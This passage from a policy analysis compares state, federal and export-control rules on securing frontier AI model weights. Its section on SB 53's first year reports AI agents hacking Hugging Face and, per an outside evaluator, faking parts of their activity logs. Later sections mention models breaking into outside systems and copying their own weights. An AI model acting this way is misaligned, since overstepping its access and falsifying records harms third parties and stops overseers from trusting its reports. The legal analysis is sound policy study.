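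SB 53 sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if it learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. This is of limited help when weights are stolen, because the theft counts as a critical safety incident only after it has led to harm. The developer therefore wouldn't have to warn the police under this rule that a first attack using the stolen weights was likely.

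A report can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office and the Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals each year. The law does not provide for warning other countries.

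### Penalties and federal standards

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, one violation could cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, far below the EU's 3%. Several violations could add up to more, although the law does not specify how to count them when a company neglects the same control for a year.

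A large developer faces penalties if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Losing the weights does not in itself incur a penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so there is little means of enforcing that duty.

A company may be able to satisfy California's incident reporting rules by following federal ones instead. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated document then complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, even if it reports only to the federal government.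 If it fails to meet them, it violates SB 53. The company would still need a framework with a section on weights, because this option covers only incident reporting.

CIO Dive reported that Newsom had promised to align the state's rules with any national standards that maintained or exceeded its protections. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

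### The first year

The reporting rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The breach showed how narrow the rules are, though it did not involve the theft of OpenAI's weights. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

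Whether Snow was right depends on the deception clause. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. They still doubted that the attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in an independent report that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, as Mission Local notes. This finding makes the case for a mandatory report stronger than when Snow spoke.

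OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the breach the company asked for a tougher SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

A complaint has also raised the duty to follow one's own framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. This remains an allegation. Outsiders can detect this kind of breach by checking a company's website, but they cannot check whether the company encrypts its weights as promised.

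Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it in November 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but not SB 53. The suit could still rely on SB 53, because an unfair competition claim in California can rest on a breach of another law. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

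According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. This matters for weight security because SB 53's reporting deadlines run from discovery, so a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time to report.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, appeared the same month. It is more a guide for the officials implementing the law than an audit of how companies have behaved. Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" but treat basic questions as open, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. For weight security, the level of detail matters most, because a company can break only the commitments it has made. They also want the state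 to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen outside evaluation.

Two new California laws may also improve outside checking. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AB 1405 and SB 813 create a state-recognised framework for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations. The framework could supply the auditors that SB 53 lacks, but SB 53 does not require a developer to hire one to inspect its weight security.

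In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry in which it suggested it might use its own authority to override state AI laws. That December, Bonta joined 23 attorneys general in opposing the idea, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so a federal decision to override California's would probably affect theirs too.

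## New York and Illinois: the California model with audits and faster reporting

New York first enacted the kind of general security standard that California had rejected. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required large developers to have reasonable protections for their frontier models. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced this standard with California's duty to write and follow a security plan. Illinois adopted much the same text in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

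### The standard New York first signed

The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), put its security standard in the definition of a "safety and security protocol", a written document that a large developer had to implement before deploying a frontier model. To qualify, the document had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that would, if they worked, appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". A company that wrote down weak protections and followed them would therefore still have broken the law.

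Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting alone in ways that would be criminal for a human. The harm could result from how a company stored, used or released a model. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted against the developer only under certain conditions, one of which was that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented it. If someone had used stolen weights in an attack, an important question would therefore have been whether reasonable security would have stopped the theft.

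The standard had weaknesses. As with SB 1047, courts would have had to decide what "reasonable" meant, and the duty began only when a company was about to deploy a model. Deployment included most internal use but not development, so a company could have left a model poorly protected throughout its training. An earlier Senate print of the bill would have required new developers to write a protocol before training and all large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill.

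### What the amendment changed

Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing to changes that the legislature still had to pass. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the agreed text weakened developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the amending bill as signed on 27 March 2026. The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so its stronger standard was apparently in force for eight days.

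| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a security duty | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| Security wording | "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" | "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" |
| Attackers mentioned | "sophisticated actors" | "internal or external parties" |
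| When a theft of weights is reportable | If it gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | If it results in death or bodily injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the protocol with a frontier AI framework like California's and repeats California's clause on weights. It no longer requires security to be "reasonable". A court would now compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework, rather than comparing its protections with the threat, as it would have under the original Act. The legislature's findings still mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but statutory findings do not create a duty.

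After the change in coverage, a well-funded laboratory with few sales has no security duty, as in California. The original Act would have imposed one because of the laboratory's spending on training. The Attorney General can also no longer use the Act to ask a court to order improvements, and can seek only money under it, although remedies under other laws remain.

The amendment did improve the law in some respects. It explicitly mentions weights and insiders, and its reference to "unreleased" weights makes it much clearer that a company must describe how it protects a model before launch. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each matter, whereas California requires only a description of the company's approach. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a framework offering only "controls appropriate to the risk" is too vague to comply.

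### What the New York regulator could require

The amendment created an office called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services. The department regulates the state's banks and insurers and already writes binding cybersecurity rules for banks. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, would oversee the law's introduction.

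Large developers pay for the office's work and must register with it before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Those that don't register face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Registration has opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November.

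The office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It could argue that this lets it prescribe how companies protect model weights, because the clause on weights is one of those provisions. This argument would probably fail. The clause requires a company to describe its practices, and the Act requires it to follow them. A rule requiring hardware limits on outgoing data, for example, would add a duty that is not in the Act. A court might also doubt that the legislature, having just removed a requirement of reasonable protection, meant to let an agency restore one. The department's bank rules do little to support the argument, because they rest on its separate authority over financial companies.

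The office has a much stronger claim to demand information. The Act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as having companies provide information after an incident or send their frameworks to the office. Anyone can already read the published frameworks, so a rule requiring companies to send them would be useful mainly if it covered the unredacted text. New York officials might then see something closer to what the EU's AI Office receives. The office could perhaps also specify what counts as "in detail", for instance by requiring each company to identify the attackers it intends to stop.

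The office might even require companies to report weight thefts that have not hurt anyone. The statutory definition of a critical safety incident would not change, but a separate reporting rule could fit within the office's power to seek more information. Such a rule would probably do more for weight security than anything else the office can plausibly do on its own.

For now, New York regulates the possible victims of AI-assisted attacks more closely than it regulates AI developers. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a top state regulator told banks and insurers they might have to update their risk assessments when powerful new models launch. A bank may therefore have to reconsider its defences because of a new model, even though the model's developer can still choose its own level of protection.

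### Illinois: the same plan, with an auditor

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds as California's and the same clause on unreleased weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a common regulatory model among the states. A company that has written a framework for California can probably publish nearly the same one in Illinois.

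The main addition is that a large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework duty. The clause closely resembles the one that New York's legislators dropped. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. The Act does not specifically require expertise in cybersecurity, so an auditor could be very good at judging tests for dangerous capabilities but much less able to judge how a company protects a data centre.

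The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act refers only to "materials", so it is unclear whether an auditor could demand to test the security systems or would have to rely on the company's records of them.

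The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the company has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the audit's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

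The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company may remove details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, among other reasons. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the company make the same redactions. New York's abandoned clause would have permitted redactions in the officials' copy only where federal law required them. In Illinois, the findings on weight security are among the most likely to be redacted, so officials may learn that the auditor found a deviation without learning what it was.

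### What an audit would catch

If a company promised two-person approval for copying weights but never turned it on, California would probably learn of this only from an employee or an investigation. In Illinois, an auditor with adequate access should find it, and the Attorney General could use the finding to sue the company for breaching its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to have an audit carries the same penalties.

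If a company's framework promises only basic protection and the company provides it, the auditor should find that the company has complied, even if a competent criminal gang could steal the weights. An outside standard matters only to the extent that the company adopts it. A framework that committed the company to RAND's SL3, for instance, would give the auditor a demanding standard to check against. But audits may give companies more reason to make vague promises, because an auditor will now test precise ones.

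The Illinois Act amends the state's general whistleblower law to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. A data centre technician who reported that the approval control was off would be protected even if managing catastrophic risk was not part of their job.

The Illinois Act takes general effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, a date some summaries omit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) also gives the 2028 date for audits. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before its audit duty begins. Registration, incident reporting and the ban on misleading statements begin in 2027, but for that year Illinois will not require anyone to describe or follow a plan for securing weights. The Act sets no deadline for completing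 the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later.

### Reporting within 72 hours

New York and Illinois both require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Pozza, Scott and White call New York's deadline a marked departure from California's law. The 72 hours can begin once a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company cannot delay its report until it has finished investigating.

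The faster deadline does little for a theft that hurts no one, because both states kept California's condition that a theft of weights counts as an incident under the clause on weights only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's code of practice allows two more days but covers suspected thefts whether or not anyone is hurt. New York's original Act would have required developers to report a theft within 72 hours even if no one was hurt, provided the theft gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

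New York's office has more freedom than its counterparts to share reports. It may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the Act does not expressly limit that phrase to American entities. The office might therefore be able to warn a foreign government whose hospitals or banks were in danger. Illinois lists the recipients as the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government.

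The states also differ in how far federal rules could replace their own. New York, like California, may let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule, but they must send New York a copy of each report. Illinois allows compliance with a designated federal law or guidance document to count as compliance with the whole Act. That law or document must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act, and must require independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting. These conditions do not specifically mention weights, so a company could argue that a federal scheme with no clause on weight security was still substantially equivalent.

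The federal government may instead try to stop the states from regulating at all. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

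## US federal rules: from mandatory reporting to voluntary review

No federal law requires frontier developers in general to protect their model weights. An executive order issued by President Biden required them to tell the government how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked it after almost fifteen months, on the day he returned to office in January 2025. His administration has since relied on voluntary arrangements, and the bills in Congress that would require more have not become law.

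### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 instructed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security. Until the department wrote a more exact definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later used. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10^23.

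Each company had to report who owned and possessed the weights of such a model, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. It also had to describe how it protected the training process against sophisticated threats, and share the results of its safety tests. Possession mattered separately from ownership because a developer often keeps copies of the weights on a cloud company's machines.

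The order set no minimum level of security, so a company with weak security could have complied by reporting it. The legal basis probably explains the lack of a minimum. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including a power to demand information. Requiring a company to describe its security is a fairly ordinary use of that power, but an order to improve it would have been much easier to challenge in court.

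Even so, the federal reports could have given officials information that California's SB 53 does not, because they were supposed to describe the protections a company actually had. A framework under SB 53 contains a company's promises, often with the sensitive parts removed. An official who read all the federal reports could have noticed that one developer was well behind the others and told it so privately.

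In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, proposed a rule to require the reports every quarter. Companies would have reported any training run above the threshold that they had under way or planned for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions, including questions about how they secured their weights. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Trump took office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148.

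The Congressional Research Service also describes an apparent shift in federal attention since then, from making models safe to protecting them from outside attack. Federal officials now talk more about the theft of weights, but developers so far have fewer duties than before, because they no longer have to report how they prevent it.

### Security as a condition of defence contracts

The Pentagon can set security requirements for its suppliers. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 reportedly directs it to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to apply that framework through its contracts. The standards would be prescribed, but they would bind only companies that want the Pentagon's business.

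How much such a standard improves weight security depends on which copies of the model it covers. Suppose a company runs the same model for the Pentagon on an isolated network and for the public on ordinary commercial servers. A contract that protected only the Pentagon's copy would do little to keep foreign actors from getting the model, because a thief would take it from the commercial servers. A contract that covered every copy would in effect regulate the company's whole business. Until the Pentagon puts the framework into its contracts, section 1513 places duties on the department, not on developers.

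### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that created a voluntary review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Biden's order used training compute instead. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

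The security terms in the order's framework apply to the models that developers share with the government. Access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" requirements, among others. These terms seem designed to protect a company's model while officials test it, and they do not require the company to protect the copies on its own servers. The order doesn't specify whether the government would receive a copy of the weights or only use the model remotely.

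The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. A voluntary programme meant to improve security could therefore give them another target, particularly if it involved copies of weights.

The order's opening section commits the United States to protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but no later section requires developers to prevent such theft. The Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That could apply to someone who used an AI agent to steal weights, but it would not affect a developer whose weak security had made the theft easy.

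National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump issued three days after the order, may do more for weight security in practice. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include sharing information, testing systems together and giving technical support. RAND thought companies would probably need this sort of help to reach SL5. However, a developer that refused the help would face no penalty under the memorandum.

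The agencies had until 1 August to design the review framework. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still not public in mid-October. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The unpublished terms may also include conditions on a developer's own security, but outsiders cannot know whether they do.

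Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's disclaimer. Companies may well feel less free to refuse than the order's text implies, especially since the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model that summer. But pressure to let officials test a model pushes companies to secure its weights only if the officials also ask about weight security.

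### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". That summer, models from several companies had broken into outside systems, and the accord mostly addresses that problem.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes its four elements: each company sets up controls, assigns staff to oversee them, hires an outside auditor and has an independent committee review the results. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) adds that the controls should monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, and the oversight staff should have enough power to stop models from hacking other systems.

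Neither account mentions model weights or the people who might steal them. A company could decide that its "robust internal controls" should include weight security, which its auditor could then check. Controls that stop a model from breaking into other companies' systems might also make it harder for the model to copy its own weights out. But a signatory could apparently do everything the accounts describe and still leave its weights poorly protected against theft by a bribed engineer.

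The accord also has no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Meta signed it after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, perhaps because the accord commits a company to much less. The text leaves room for legislation: over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

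Self-policing depends on executives listening to their staff. Lau and colleagues note that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

### Two House proposals

Congress has been more willing to discuss federal safety rules since it failed to agree on simply blocking state ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Later proposals have combined a narrower limit on state laws with federal duties for developers.

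In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026). Obernolte followed it in July with H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which is shorter and in several ways stricter. Both use the 10^26 threshold and would require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their weights.

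| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must write a framework | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Deadline for reporting a theft of weights | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | A licensed verifier every six months | A yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier at least every six months for the very largest developers |
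| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Those on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, with no end date |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover some well-funded laboratories whose sales are too low for the state laws to cover them. But a laboratory with no sales would still not have to write a framework.

### When the theft itself is reportable

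Under both proposals, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. If a spy copied a model in San Francisco, California's clause on weights would require no report until somebody died or was injured. The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers of any size to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that the theft had happened.

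The duty to report would apply to any unauthorized access, even if the intruder copied nothing. Read literally, it would cover an engineer who opened a restricted folder out of curiosity. Commerce might receive many minor reports, but that seems a smaller problem than not hearing about a serious theft for six months. The bill also drops the requirement that a loss of control cause injury, so it would probably have covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

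State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. Otherwise, the bill limits access to officials with a specific need for the information. It has no procedure for warning a foreign government whose hospitals might be attacked next.

### A possible federal minimum

The FRONTIER Act's most important difference from the state laws is that it would let a federal official set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to issue these requirements within 180 days and review them every year. They must address every subject a framework has to cover, including "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The word "nonpublic" avoids the uncertainty over "unreleased" in California's law, since weights that remain on the developer's servers are clearly not public.

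If the Under Secretary required every framework to include a commitment to defences equivalent to RAND's SL3, companies would have to meet that standard, because the bill requires them to comply with their own frameworks. Companies would still write their own plans, but they could no longer choose very weak ones.

The bill may not actually give the Under Secretary this power. "Minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" could mean only that a framework must describe certain things, not that the company's security must reach a certain level. The drafting also complicates enforcement, because the ordinary penalties apply to violations of section 4, which contains the duty to have a framework, while the power to set minimum requirements is in section 3. The government could argue that a framework below the minimum also violates section 4, but it would be better for Congress to settle this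 in the text.

### Who would check, and what a breach would cost

The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the federal auditor could demand access to staff and systems as well as the "materials" an Illinois auditor may see. The federal auditor could therefore test whether two-person approval for copying weights was switched on, instead of relying on a document that described it.

The verifier for the very largest developers would also have to judge whether the company's plan is adequate, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A verifier could conclude that an extremely useful model met this test even if a competent criminal group could steal it. When a verifier recommends improvements, the company would have to describe how it will respond, but Commerce would decide by regulation when the improvements become mandatory.

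Federal officials would see more than state officials do. A company could redact its published framework, but it would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could also get a verifier's complete report on request.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a company promised two-person approval and left that control off for 100 days, it could owe up to $100 million. A court could also order the company to fix the problem. But the bill's ban on misleading statements covers only the reports that accompany a model's release, not the framework where a company describes its weight security. The bill also lacks the June draft's whistleblower protections, although employees are among the people most likely to know that a control is off.

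The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each. The Secretary could tie the restrictions to "specified safeguards or security measures", and so stop a company from using a model until it had secured the weights. An order would not recover a copy already stolen, and a foreign thief would have no reason to obey it.

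### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting, expressly including reports of stolen weights. This would displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state could argue that its existing obligations are not "new", but because the Act bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, it seems that Obernolte meant to cover existing ones.

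The July bill might leave states free to require good security directly. A rule that developers must have "reasonable" cybersecurity protections, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, seems to fall outside all three areas because it would not by itself require a company to disclose anything, hire an auditor or report an incident. The June draft would probably displace such a rule for three years if the rule specifically regulated model development. The July bill therefore restricts existing state laws more than the June draft does, but it may leave more room for the stronger security rule in SB 1047.

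### Other bills and their prospects

Other members of Congress have focused on foreign spies or on the dangers of the models themselves. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly. The bill would direct the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance against foreign theft, sabotage and espionage, including recommended protections for model weights. The NSA knows far more than most regulators about how intelligence services steal, so its advice could be valuable for SL4 and SL5, where RAND's experts disagreed most. Companies would not have to follow the guidance, though a later law or contract could make parts of it binding.

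Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to conduct mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. When Trump signed his order in June setting up voluntary reviews, Hawley supported it but said he "would go farther", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). A mandatory review of a model might not examine how well the company protects the model's weights.

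None of these proposals has an easy route into law. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Duball writes that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson has dismissed the recommendations of an earlier House task force, which Obernolte co-chaired, as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

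## US export controls on model weights

Export control law can indirectly require developers to secure model weights. It requires a licence to send a controlled item abroad or reveal it to a foreign national, so a company with controlled weights has to limit who can access them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the weights of the largest closed models, then abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the department used export control law to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models.

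### How a licence rule works as a security duty

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning certain kinds of technical information. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending an item out of the country in any manner is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The rules treat such a release, which lawyers call a deemed export, as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

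If a model's weights need an export licence, a company in San Francisco would break the law by letting a Canadian engineer examine them without one, even if the file never left the building. To comply, the company would have to know which employees can open the file, check their nationality and keep everyone else out. Much of this is ordinary good security, but the rule screens people by citizenship rather than trustworthiness, so it would not stop an American engineer whom a spy had bribed.

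Under the regulations, moving encrypted technology across a border does not count as an export if the encryption meets a federal standard or works equally well, no outsider has the means to decrypt the data, and the company does not intend to store it in Russia, China or certain other countries. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland without a licence, although decrypting them there to run the model might require one.

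### When someone steals the weights

A company whose model weights are stolen has generally not violated US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that the "unwitting victim" of a database hack is not responsible for the theft. The hacker is responsible, because anyone who uses a password or other means of access to release technology needs the same authorisation as an exporter. A foreign spy who copies controlled weights therefore violates US export law, though the law is unlikely to deter them.

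The company would be liable if it conspired with the thief, or if it put the technology into a database with "knowledge" that the thief would later take it without a licence. Giving out a password with similar knowledge is also a violation. The legal definition of "knowledge", which NYU Compliance & Enforcement reproduces, includes awareness of a "high probability" as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts.

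A company could well be liable if its security team reports that a contractor is sending files to a foreign government and managers give him access to the weights anyway. A general warning that foreign intelligence services want its weights is probably not enough to make it liable, because every frontier developer has had that warning and the bureau's example concerns a particular thief. The rules also do not treat "theoretical or potential access" as a release, so leaving a file poorly protected is not in itself a violation, though it can be under Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

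How the regulations apply is less clear if the thief posts the weights online. They do not cover published information, and a commenter on the bureau's 2015 proposal noted that its definition of "published" did not address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The bureau agreed, adding only that other laws deal with such cases. A licence requirement would achieve little anyway once anyone could download the file.

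### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration announced the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Much of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created a new entry on the export control list, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, gives the threshold as 10^26 operations used in training.

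Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence unless an exception applied. The bureau would have presumed approval for 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and denial for everywhere else.

The rule also covered weights produced abroad in data centres with certain American-controlled chips, including versions that were later fine-tuned or compressed. A French company that trained a model above the threshold on such chips in Norway could have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil. For cloud companies, renting out computing power to certain foreign companies to train a 4E091 model was a "red flag", a sign of a possible violation that the supplier should investigate.

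Published weights were exempt, so a company could have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but not to release them to the whole world. The exemption has a practical justification, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out. But it leaves a gap if the purpose is to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands.

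The diffusion rule came closer than any other federal measure to prescribing a security standard for the facilities where frontier models run. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), it set new security requirements for storing advanced AI chips. It also revised a programme that lets approved data centres abroad receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for a few provisions.

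These conditions would have helped to protect any weights in the same buildings. But they applied only when chips were exported, so they would probably have done little to protect the copies that American companies keep in the United States, which are also the obvious targets for theft.

### A rescission that left the text in place

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and promised to publish a notice in the Federal Register and issue a replacement.

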